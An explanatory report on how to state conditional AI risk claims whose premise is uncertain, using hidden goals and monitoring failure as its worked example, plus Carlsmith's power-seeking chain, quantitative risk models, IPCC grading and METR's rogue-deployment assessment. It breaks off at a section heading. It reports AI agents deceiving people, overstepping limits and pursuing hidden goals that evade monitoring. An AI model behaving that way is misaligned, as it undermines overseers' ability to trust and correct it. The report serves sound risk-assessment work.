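# Reporting conditional AI risk claims when the premise is highly uncertain

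## What a conditional risk claim says and leaves open

A conditional risk claim is a statement in a risk assessment of the form "if A, then B", such as "if the river rises two metres, the embankment fails". The person who makes it claims that A would lead to B, without claiming that A is true. A is called the premise, or antecedent. The mechanism is the causal explanation of how the premise leads to the harm, and confidence in the mechanism is confidence in B, given A.

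Assessments of advanced AI contain many conditional risk claims because there is often fair evidence about what would follow from a dangerous property but very little about whether any system has it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a typical one in a sabotage risk report of February 2026. It judged that the harm in question would be "highly plausible" if AI models routinely carried out significant technical work with very little human oversight. It added that the likelihood would also depend on how far the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them.

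This report uses one example throughout: "If this system pursues hidden goals, current monitoring will fail to catch it before serious harm." H is the premise that the system pursues hidden goals, and F is the outcome that monitoring fails to catch it before serious harm. A system pursues hidden goals when it looks well behaved but works towards some end that its developers did not intend and that it does not disclose. Monitoring is the developer's routine checking of a system in use, in which people and automated filters read its outputs, its actions and often its written reasoning, and flag whatever looks wrong. The example assumes that the probability of H is 2%, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 20%, and that the probability of F given H is 80%. Nobody has measured these numbers, which are only meant to illustrate the arithmetic.

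The example has a vague premise and a firmer mechanism because researchers can test the mechanism by making H true on purpose. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and then had separate teams try to discover it, as *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) recounts. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits the same group with introducing the "alignment audit", a systematic check on whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden objectives. Such an exercise gives evidence about detection given H, at least for the kind of goal they planted, but not about how often such goals arise without being planted.

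The evidence on that second matter is thin. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that studies have not shown deployed frontier models to have persistent malign objectives, though models have taken related harmful actions in staged tests. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 alignment risk update that it did not believe one restricted model had "dangerous coherent goals". That is a considered judgement by people with unusual access, but it does not include an estimate of how often such goals occur.

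### From the two parts to a total

The conditional probability of F given H, written P(F|H), is the probability of F on the supposition that H is true. The joint probability of H and F is the probability that both are true. Thomas Bayes stated the rule that connects them in 1763:

P(H and F) = P(H) × P(F|H)

With the figures above, the probability that the system pursues hidden goals and monitoring fails is 2% × 80% = 1.6%. We can picture this as a thousand equally probable ways the world might be, a device Dorothy Edgington uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). In 20 of these, the system pursues hidden goals. Monitoring fails in 16 of those 20 and catches the system in time in the other four. In the remaining 980, there are no hidden goals.

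As the premise's probability rises from 0.1% to 20%, the two ends of its range, the joint probability rises from 0.08% to 16%, a factor of two hundred. If the premise stays at 2% and experts' estimates for the mechanism vary from 60% to 95%, the joint probability varies only from 1.2% to 1.9%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the joint probability therefore comes from the premise, and further work on the mechanism would barely narrow it. Even proof that monitoring always fails against hidden goals would raise the joint probability only from 1.6% to 2%.

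The 1.6% is a forecast, meaning an unconditional estimate of an event's probability. The 80% becomes part of a forecast only when someone supplies a probability for H.

Nor is 1.6% the whole risk from the system, because serious harm can also come about without hidden goals. A person with bad intentions may direct the system to do damage, or a coding agent may simply make a mistake that opens a security hole. The full sum has two terms:

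P(harm) = P(H) × P(harm|H) + P(not H) × P(harm|not H)

If P(harm|H) is 80%, as in the example, and the chance of serious harm without hidden goals is 0.5%, the total chance of serious harm is 1.6% + 0.49%, or about 2.1%. If the probability of the premise is at the bottom of its range, the total falls to about 0.58%, and about six-sevenths of that comes from the second term, harm without hidden goals. A conditional claim about hidden goals gives no information about that term. Refuting the claim therefore doesn't show that the system is safe, and even if the claim is established, the system's overall risk is still unknown.

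### What the "if" means

When an assessor writes "high confidence" next to the example sentence, the claim they are confident in depends on the meaning of "if", which philosophers still disagree about.

Logic textbooks teach the material conditional, which treats "if A, then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and as true in every other case. It is therefore equivalent to "not A, or B". Some everyday inferences support this reading. For example, if all you know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red, you can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is. The reading also works well in mathematics, where people reason from premises they take as given.

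With uncertain premises it goes badly wrong. The claim "not H, or F" is true in 996 of the thousand possibilities: the 980 without hidden goals and the 16 in which monitoring fails. Its probability is 99.6%, and most of that has nothing to do with monitoring. The opposite claim, that if the system pursues hidden goals monitoring *will* catch it, scores 98.4% by the same method. And the less likely the premise, the more probable the conditional becomes:

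| P(H) | P(F given H) | P(H and F) | P("not H, or F") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 99.98% |
| 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 96% |

On this reading, good news about the system's goals would support the claim that its monitoring is useless. The material reading overstates the conditional probability by P(not F|H) × P(not H), here 20% × 98%, or 19.6 percentage points. This gap grows as the mechanism gets weaker. In Edgington's example, someone is 90% sure that Sue won't be offered a job and thinks it only 10% likely that Sue would decline an offer if she got one. The material reading makes "if they offer Sue the job, she will decline it" 91% probable.

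The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the textbook reading by arguing that a conditional that is true only because its premise is false is still true, though misleading to assert. Edgington replies, rightly it seems, that the problem arises in belief, before anyone asserts anything. A person can think that a party will probably lose an election and also reject the claim that if the party wins, it will double income tax, and nobody would call that person illogical.

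 Whatever "high confidence" refers to in a risk assessment, it must not be the 99.6%.

The suppositional reading does better. To judge "if A, then B", you suppose that A is true, change your other beliefs as little as you can, and ask how probable B is. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test, after Frank Ramsey, who described it in 1929. Ernest Adams developed it into a theory in the 1960s. Under Adams's thesis, a conditional is as acceptable as its "then" part is probable given its "if" part. In the example, you set aside the 980 possibilities without hidden goals and look only at the other 20. Monitoring fails in 16 of them, so confidence in the claim should be 80%, whether the probability of H is 20% or 0.1%.

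David Lewis proved in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. His *Probabilities of Conditionals II* extends the proof to close some loopholes. So on this reading, the 80% is the probability of one statement supposing another is true, not the probability that some statement is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes Ramsey's remark that if the premise turns out false, the degrees of belief "are rendered void". They work like a bet that is called off. If the system never had hidden goals, nobody can score the 80% estimate as right or wrong, so an assessor who considers only unlikely premises may never build up a track record.

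The 80% is also an average over the kinds of system that might have hidden goals. The probability of F given H can therefore change once we know more about the system, just as a match that would light if struck may not light if it is soaked first. Suppose three-quarters of the probability of H belongs to highly capable systems, against which monitoring fails 95% of the time, and a quarter to less capable ones, against which it fails 35% of the time. The average is 80%, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

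Adams's thesis is disputed as an account of ordinary speech. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that experiments do not support the thesis or its close relatives well. Without settling that dispute, a risk assessor can stipulate in the text that confidence in a conditional means P(F|H).

### "If it does" and "if it did"

The probability assigned to a conditional claim can also depend on whether the claim is indicative or counterfactual. The indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is hard to deny, since somebody killed Kennedy. Most people reject the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Edgington (2008) treats a conditional as a statement of the "then" part under a supposition, and asks whether that account extends to counterfactuals.

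The same split appears as soon as a system has been running for a while. Imagine a better monitor than the one in the example, which would catch 70% of systems with hidden goals within a year and never raises a false alarm. The year passes without an alarm. Consider two sentences:

- "If this system pursued hidden goals last year, monitoring missed it." This is certain, because there was no alarm.
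- "If this system had pursued hidden goals last year, monitoring would have missed it." This is 30% probable, because the monitor would probably have caught it.

The indicative's probability reflects the evidence of the quiet year, while the counterfactual is about how good the monitor is. As a rough rule, a counterfactual has the probability that the matching indicative had before the evidence came in. The quiet year also lowers the probability of the premise, H, from 2% to about 0.6%. Reporting the indicative as "certain" after that year would make a decent monitor look worthless, so an assessor who wants to describe the monitor should use the counterfactual or give the indicative's probability from the start of the year.

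For claims about the future, the two forms usually agree. In Edgington's example, a speaker warns someone not to enter a building, saying, "If you go in you will get hurt." The roof then collapses, and the speaker can fairly say, "if you had gone in you would have got hurt." The running example is also about the future, so its 80% can apply to both forms.

### Likelihood and confidence

Assessment reports also distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence behind a finding is and how far experts agree on it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns climate scientists not to interpret confidence as a probability. US intelligence agencies have a similar rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence,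 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

A finding can have a high likelihood and low confidence, or the reverse. In the example, "This system does not pursue hidden goals" has a likelihood of 98%, which is "almost certain" on the intelligence scale. Confidence in that finding is low because the evidence is also consistent with 80% or 99.9%. If a monitor has checked many thousands of harmless records and raised a false alarm on 0.3% of them, the likelihood of a false alarm on the next harmless record is 0.3%, and confidence in that figure is high.

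People can confuse likelihood with confidence even where an institution has rules for the terms. The National Intelligence University found that the intelligence directive never defined its confidence levels, and that analysts and agencies came to use the term inconsistently. A conditional claim allows more confusion because likelihood and confidence can each apply to the premise, the mechanism or the two combined. "High confidence" beside the example sentence might mean that many good experiments support the 80%, but a reader could also take it to mean that 80% is a high number or that the harm itself is probable.

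In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic considers severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to be very unlikely in its models, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate the catastrophic harm. The reassurance therefore depends mainly on the premise being unlikely, and experiments with planted goals cannot measure how likely it is.

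An assessor with the figures from the example could print 80% beside the sentence, since that is what the sentence means on the suppositional reading. The assessor could also multiply through and print 1.6%, or a range from 0.08% to 16%, or print 2% and 80% separately, each with its own grade of confidence. Another option is to move the sentence to the back of the document because its premise is so unlikely. None of these choices is an arithmetic error, but each would give a hurried reader a different idea of the danger, so the assessor still has to decide what the report should print beside the sentence.

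## The case for multiplying through to a total probability

One view is that the assessor should put a probability on every premise, multiply the probabilities together and publish the total with its parts. The example sentence would then include 2%, 80% and their product, 1.6%.

A reader who is told only that monitoring would probably fail if the system pursued hidden goals can't decide how worried to be without also knowing how likely the system is to pursue them. If the report doesn't give a probability, readers will make up their own. One may assume 0.1% and another 20%, without knowing that they disagree. The assessor has examined the system and can make a better guess than readers who have less evidence.

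Legal and technical definitions of risk also support multiplying through. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking an AI system's risk over time, defines risk as the expected size of the harm. Suppose the harm in the running example would cost $1 billion. The expected loss from hidden goals is then 1.6% of that, or $16 million. Using the 80% instead would give $800 million, which is right only for someone certain that the system has hidden goals.

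### Six premises and a product

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked through the best-known example while at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He wanted the probability that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would involve. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises, each conditional on all those before it:

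1. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
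5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The multiplication is the two-part rule from the running example, applied five times:

65% × 80% = 52%
52% × 40% = 20.8%
20.8% × 65% = 13.5%
13.5% × 40% = 5.4%
5.4% × 95% = 5.1%

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. He gives premise 4 as much as 65% because he assumes that premises 2 and 3 hold, so tempting but misaligned systems are already on the market. The unconditional probability of a trillion-dollar failure would be lower, and multiplying it by the other premises' probabilities would wrongly count the same doubts twice.

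He gives figures because he thinks they convey his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and help people disagree more productively. He also gives reasons for each figure, which critics can dispute. His 20% doubt about premise 2, for instance, comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, and that collections of specialised systems perform most tasks. Readers can also substitute their own numbers, as he invites them to do for premise 1. A reader in late 2026 who regards that premise as certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%.

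The chain of premises also shows how many separate things have to happen for a claim to be true. Someone who judges "AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070" as a single claim may never notice how many there are. Carlsmith lists several dangers of breaking a claim up, but he points out that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide these conditions. As a check, he redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak support, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

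The product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he describes, because that catastrophe could still happen if some of the premises were false. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The report's update gives no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot check the new total as they can the old one.

### Where the reviewers parted

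Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own total probabilities, ranging from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, and the median is about 3%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, later estimated probabilities for the same premises.

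Nine of the twelve gave a figure for all six premises, and their answers show where the spread comes from:

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 800 |
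| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 190 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 2 |

Thorstad gave the lowest figure for both premise 3 and premise 5. If we replace each with Carlsmith's 40% and keep Thorstad's other four answers, the total rises from 0.00002% to 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and whether people could recover after power-seeking systems had done great damage.

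A less extreme pair is more typical. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, arrived at 0.4% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 30%, about 74 times as much. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of five, since Garfinkel gave it 15% and Lifland 75%. Premise 5 contributes a factor of 2.7, premise 1 a factor of 2.2, and the other three less than two each. With only the totals, the two would know they disagreed badly, but the breakdown shows that premise 3 is the place to start. Garfinkel explained in his comments that he gave it a low probability because he thought it might prove easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

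Multiplying through also shows when a reviewer's stated total differs from the product of his answers. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but his stated total was 65%. He suspected, as Soares did, that long chains of premises push totals down. Whether or not he was right, a reader can see that 21 percentage points of his estimate don't come from the six premises, and can ask him what they are based on.

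### When the factors are themselves uncertain

A single figure, such as 40% for premise 5, summarises a great deal of uncertainty. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes that uncertainty in the calculation. An economist with a background in health wrote the essay for a prize contest on AI risk, using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when reasonable-looking estimates predict many.

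The economist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. They gave a probability for each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed the invention of human-level AI. A spreadsheet then picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers to get a total probability. It repeated this 5,000 times.

Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, but about half of the simulated totals are below 3%, and about one in twenty is 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 simulated totals. This is the 5,000th root of their product, so very small totals lower it sharply.

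Many total probabilities are low because later steps in a chain can't make up for an unlikely one. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give a total of 1.3%, and adding a step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%.

Suppose a harm needs two steps, and each step has a probability of either 90% or 1%, with an even chance of each. The average for each step is 45.5%, and multiplying the two averages gives 20.7%. But there are four equally likely cases, in which the harm has a probability of 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.01%. The geometric mean of these is 0.9%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* says "means are misleading" in the sense that the risk is below 1% in three of the four cases and isn't close to 20.7% in any of them.

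The mean misleads as a description of the cases, but it is still the right number for a forecast. Someone who has to bet before learning which case holds should use 20.7%, because that is how often the harm would happen over many such bets. When the factors are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so simulating the uncertainty doesn't change the forecast. In the essay, the simple mean of the simulated totals is still around 15%. Treating 1.6% as the chance of catastrophe would cut the estimate of expected harm roughly tenfold for no good reason, and the essay concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds.

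The spread matters for a different decision, which is how much to spend on finding out which case we are in. If half of the possible cases are nearly harmless and a few are terrible, finding out is worth a lot of money, and the economist recommends that funders pay for it.

The simulation is inaccurate when answers are correlated, as the essay acknowledges. People who think safe systems are hard to build often also think that humanity would fail to recover from a disaster, and drawing each answer from a different person removes that correlation. For the nine reviewers who answered on all six premises, averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. This is half the 11.2% produced by multiplying each reviewer's own six answers and then averaging the totals.

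The 2% in the running example is an all-things-considered probability. Suppose instead that an assessor found 0.1%, 2% and 20% equally credible for H and reported the middle one. The probability of H would be the average of the three, 7.4%, and the total would be 5.9% instead of 1.6%. An assessor who multiplies middle guesses when the uncertainty is this lopsided will understate the risk.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

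The research organisation SaferAI has since built multiplication into a full procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps, adapted from industries such as nuclear power. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply them to nine scenarios in which people use AI in cyberattacks. Each scenario comes down to one product:

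expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of a chain like Carlsmith's, with one conditional probability for each stage that an attacker must complete. Such a model can also account for alternative methods. If any one of several methods would complete a stage, the model uses the probability that at least one of them works. For example, two independent methods with a 30% chance each give 30% + 30% − 9%, or 51%.

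Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and nine took part. The experts estimated the value of a given factor for an attacker who has an AI system, on the condition that a given test task is the hardest the system can solve. For each of 50 such questions, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

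Getting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so an AI model playing five different experts estimated the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that both the humans and the model judged, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

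The researchers carry the uncertainty through with a Monte Carlo simulation. They fit a curve to each expert's answers, draw a random value for every factor, multiply the values together, and repeat this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, which avoids the scrambling in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. In the human experts' version, the mean lies above the middle half of the results because a minority of very bad draws pull it up, as the 81% case did in the two-step example.

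Murray and colleagues contrast this with developers' current safety frameworks, which promise specific safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. They object that these frameworks never measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. They also hope that experts will be able to use published numbers to "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

Numbers are also easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers have to review it, whereas almost any outcome can be reconciled with a prediction of "significantly" more damage. Murray and colleagues ran a similar test on one of their expert reviewers. Before sending him the model, they falsified three of its twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. He was only one reviewer, but it is hard to see how he could have detected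 a similar change if the model had used words like "significant" instead of numbers.

The approach is spreading to areas with less data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes multiplying probabilities stage by stage in the same way for biological risks, where historical data are so scarce that expert panels have to supply the critical estimates.

The difficulty is greater still for a premise like H. Cyberattacks leave records, though patchy ones, and nobody doubts that attackers exist. Murray and colleagues believe their method would also suit scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and they note that loss of control has no AI-free baseline to start from. Even for cyberattacks, they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a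 workshop, reports that scenarios have become more sophisticated while methods for assigning probabilities to them remain limited. Assessors can use the new models to carry an uncertain P(H) through a calculation, but they still have to supply P(H) themselves.

### False precision

The most common objection to printing 1.6% is that it looks like a measurement when one of its two factors is little more than a guess. Supporters of the total reply that the assessor can also print the range, which runs from 0.08% to 16% across the premise's plausible values. Carlsmith does this, reporting a total of about 0.1% with low figures for his premises and about 40% with high ones. He adds that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Readers who see this are unlikely to mistake his 5% estimate for a measurement. A phrase such as "significant risk" is no more modest, since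 one reader may take it to mean 1% and another 30%, and it doesn't show how unsure the writer is.

The reply is good, provided that the range comes with a central figure and some explanation of how it was derived. The two ends alone don't determine a forecast. A range of 0.1% to 20% for H fits an average of 7.4% if the assessor finds the low, middle and high values equally credible. It also fits an average of 2% if the assessor puts about nine-tenths of the weight on 0.1% and the rest on 20%. A distribution of the kind that Murray and colleagues publish shows these weights, and a simpler report could describe them in a sentence or two.

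Printing the factors also guards against deliberate manipulation. The European Commission has not yet said how to calculate risk under the AI Act, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if companies may choose the method, because they would benefit from one that put their systems in a lower risk class. A developer who entered 0.1% for H instead of 2% would cut the total probability to a twentieth of its value. Outsiders could not spot the change if the report said only "low risk", but if it also printed the 0.1%, anyone could ask the developer to defend it.

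## The case for reporting premise and mechanism separately

A report can give both factors without giving their product. Some assessors would give one judgement about the premise and another about the mechanism, each with its own grade of confidence. The example sentence would then come with 2% for the premise and 80% for the mechanism, but not their product of 1.6%.

Supporters of separate reporting accept the multiplication rule but argue that it applies only to probabilities, not to the confidence behind them. Suppose good experiments support the 80% and little more than intuition supports the 2%. No formula combines "high" and "low" confidence into a grade for the product. A careful assessor would give the 1.6% the lower grade, and a reader who sees "1.6%, low confidence" could not tell that good experiments support the 80%.

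The two estimates can also change for different reasons. A better monitor lowers the 80% but doesn't affect the 2%, while a change in how the developer trains the system may change the 2%. If a report gives only the combined figure and it falls from 1.6% to 0.8% in a year, readers can't tell whether hidden goals became half as likely or monitoring began to catch three in five of these systems instead of one in five.

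### The climate panel's rule

Climate scientists have had a written rule for reporting premise and mechanism separately since 2010. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has one group covering the physical climate, another covering the impacts of climate change, and a third covering ways to limit it. Many findings about impacts are conditional on findings about the physical climate. Crop scientists may know very well what four degrees of warming would do to a region's harvests without having any special knowledge of whether that warming will happen.

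In the introduction to their guidance note, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to consider judging the causes and effects in such findings independently, since certainty about the causes may be low. They add that this may suit "high-consequence conditional outcomes with a high degree of certainty", which fits the running example, where the harm is serious, the mechanism fairly firm and the premise doubtful. In paragraph 8 they say more firmly that, whatever the state of the evidence, authors should evaluate and report separately how certain they are of any finding that is conditional on another. The rule also covers the reverse case, in which warming is nearly certain but its effect on one region's harvests is very uncertain.

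To grade a finding, authors first describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. Authors then describe agreement among experts as low, medium or high. The two scales form a grid of nine boxes, and confidence increases towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. Authors express confidence at one of five levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. The grid does not fix the level, so two teams could choose different levels for the same box. In the opposite corner, where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors assign no level of confidence and report only those two terms.

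Likelihood has a scale of its own, which the figures from the running example help to illustrate:

| Term | Probability | Figure from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | |
| Very likely | 90–100% | |
| Likely | 66–100% | 80%: monitoring fails, given hidden goals |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20%: top of the range for hidden goals |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 2%: central figure for hidden goals |
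| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0.1%: bottom of the range for hidden goals |

The likelihood terms overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". An author who can't choose between 0.1% and 20% can still truthfully write "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range when there is enough information to give one, and they forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

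The rules are hard to apply to a premise like H. Authors should normally have high confidence in a finding before they give it a likelihood, and H seems to have limited evidence and low agreement. On a strict reading, the assessor would print those two terms beside the premise and give no number. But the note lets authors omit the level of confidence only when it is high or very high, which suggests that they may give a likelihood in which they have less confidence if they state that level. This looser reading is better here, because someone who learns only that the evidence is limited can't tell whether the chance of hidden goals is nearer to one in a thousand or one in five, and may have to act anyway.

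### Two findings about ice

The panel's Fifth Assessment Report, the first written under the 2010 note, applies the rule to the Greenland ice sheet. It states with high confidence that sustained warming above some threshold would melt nearly all of the ice sheet over a thousand years or more, raising sea level by up to seven metres. It then places the threshold above about 1°C of warming, with low confidence, and below about 4°C, with medium confidence. The separate ratings show readers that scientists know much more about the effects of crossing the threshold than about where it is.

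The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) projects that if greenhouse gas emissions are very high, the sea will likely rise by between 0.63 and 1.01 metres by 2100, a range in which the panel has medium confidence. A separate sentence adds that a rise approaching two metres by 2100, or five metres by 2150, cannot be ruled out. The panel has low confidence in these higher figures because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. For example, Antarctic ice shelves might break up early, and the ice behind them might then collapse quickly. The doubt is about whether this will happen, since calculating the rise in sea level from the volume of lost ice is comparatively easy.

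The panel kept a possible collapse out of its main range instead of guessing its probability and widening the range to allow for it. This gave the designer of a coastal nuclear power station a two-metre case to plan for, without telling the owner of a beach car park to expect one. The panel also attached no probability to the emissions scenario, which is another premise. The finding still falls a little short of paragraph 8, because a single "low confidence" covers both the loss of ice and the rise that would follow. Separate grades would have shown that almost all the weakness is in the claim about ice loss.

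### Intelligence analysis and risk science

The US intelligence directive bans stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, which separates two properties of a single judgement. Premise and mechanism are two judgements, each with its own likelihood and confidence. An analyst could therefore obey the rule and still merge the premise and mechanism in the example: "It is very unlikely that hidden goals will lead to a failure of monitoring. We have low confidence in this judgement."

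Another requirement in the directive is closer to the IPCC's rule. Analysts must explicitly state any assumption that is the linchpin of an argument, and explain how their conclusions would change if it proved wrong. In the example, that assumption is H. An assessor who followed both the directive and the IPCC note would separately state how probable H is, how probable the failure of monitoring is given H, and how good the evidence is for each estimate.

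Researchers in risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risks, label the quality of evidence more simply, by rating the "strength of knowledge" behind each probability as strong, moderate or weak. The criteria come from Roger Flage and Terje Aven, who proposed in 2009 that assessors consider how reasonable their assumptions are, how much reliable data they have, how far experts agree and how well anyone understands the processes involved. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports some consensus that a probability with this label serves readers better than one with other kinds of statement about uncertainty.

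Wilson and colleagues explain that a sound assessment of a subject with little data will be labelled weak, but may still be better than one with more data and less transparent assumptions. An assessor who understands this has less reason to omit the premise for fear that a low grade will reflect badly on the report.

Wilson and colleagues also recommend giving a range of probabilities when knowledge is poor, and using coins and dice to show how large they are. In the example, the chance that the system pursues hidden goals is at least about that of throwing ten heads in a row, and at most slightly more than that of rolling a six. Few AI evaluators report uncertainty so carefully. In Wilson and colleagues' review of studies of fairness in AI hiring tools, results came without any estimate of how much they might vary 75% of the time.

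### Means, motive and opportunity

Assessments of advanced AI have begun to separate premise from mechanism, though mostly without grading the evidence for each. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report said in February that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, and that opinions on the likelihood of losing control varied widely. It treats what systems can do separately from what they tend to do, but it has no fixed scale like the IPCC's, so readers can't easily compare the strength of the evidence on the two.

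METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted its evidence more strictly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards). In the running example, motive corresponds roughly to the premise, and means and opportunity together to the mechanism.

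METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found on each:

- Means: where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement or stealth.
- Motive: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish the job, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
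- Opportunity: the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR then combined the three. It judged that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It gave no probabilities, and "plausibly" could cover a wide range of them. Even so, readers can see that the reassuring part of the conclusion rests on the agents' limited capabilities rather than on good motives. METR expected capabilities to advance quickly, and more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. If it had published only a verdict of "low risk", readers could not have told how soon that verdict might become outdated.

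In May METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but a second industry-wide report does not seem to have appeared yet. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November, covers only how much AI is speeding up research at one company. METR has, however, moved further towards separate reporting. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes separate analyses of alignment, which is very close to H, and control, which is very close to F. The alignment analysis would examine incidents inside a company and assess whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The control analysis would assess whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm.

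Separate grades are of limited use to readers who can't see the basis for them. The IPCC requires its authors to give a "traceable account" of each key finding, describing the evidence and the agreement in the chapter. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It also reported that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider would want to check any grade based on it.

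### Different people for the story and the price

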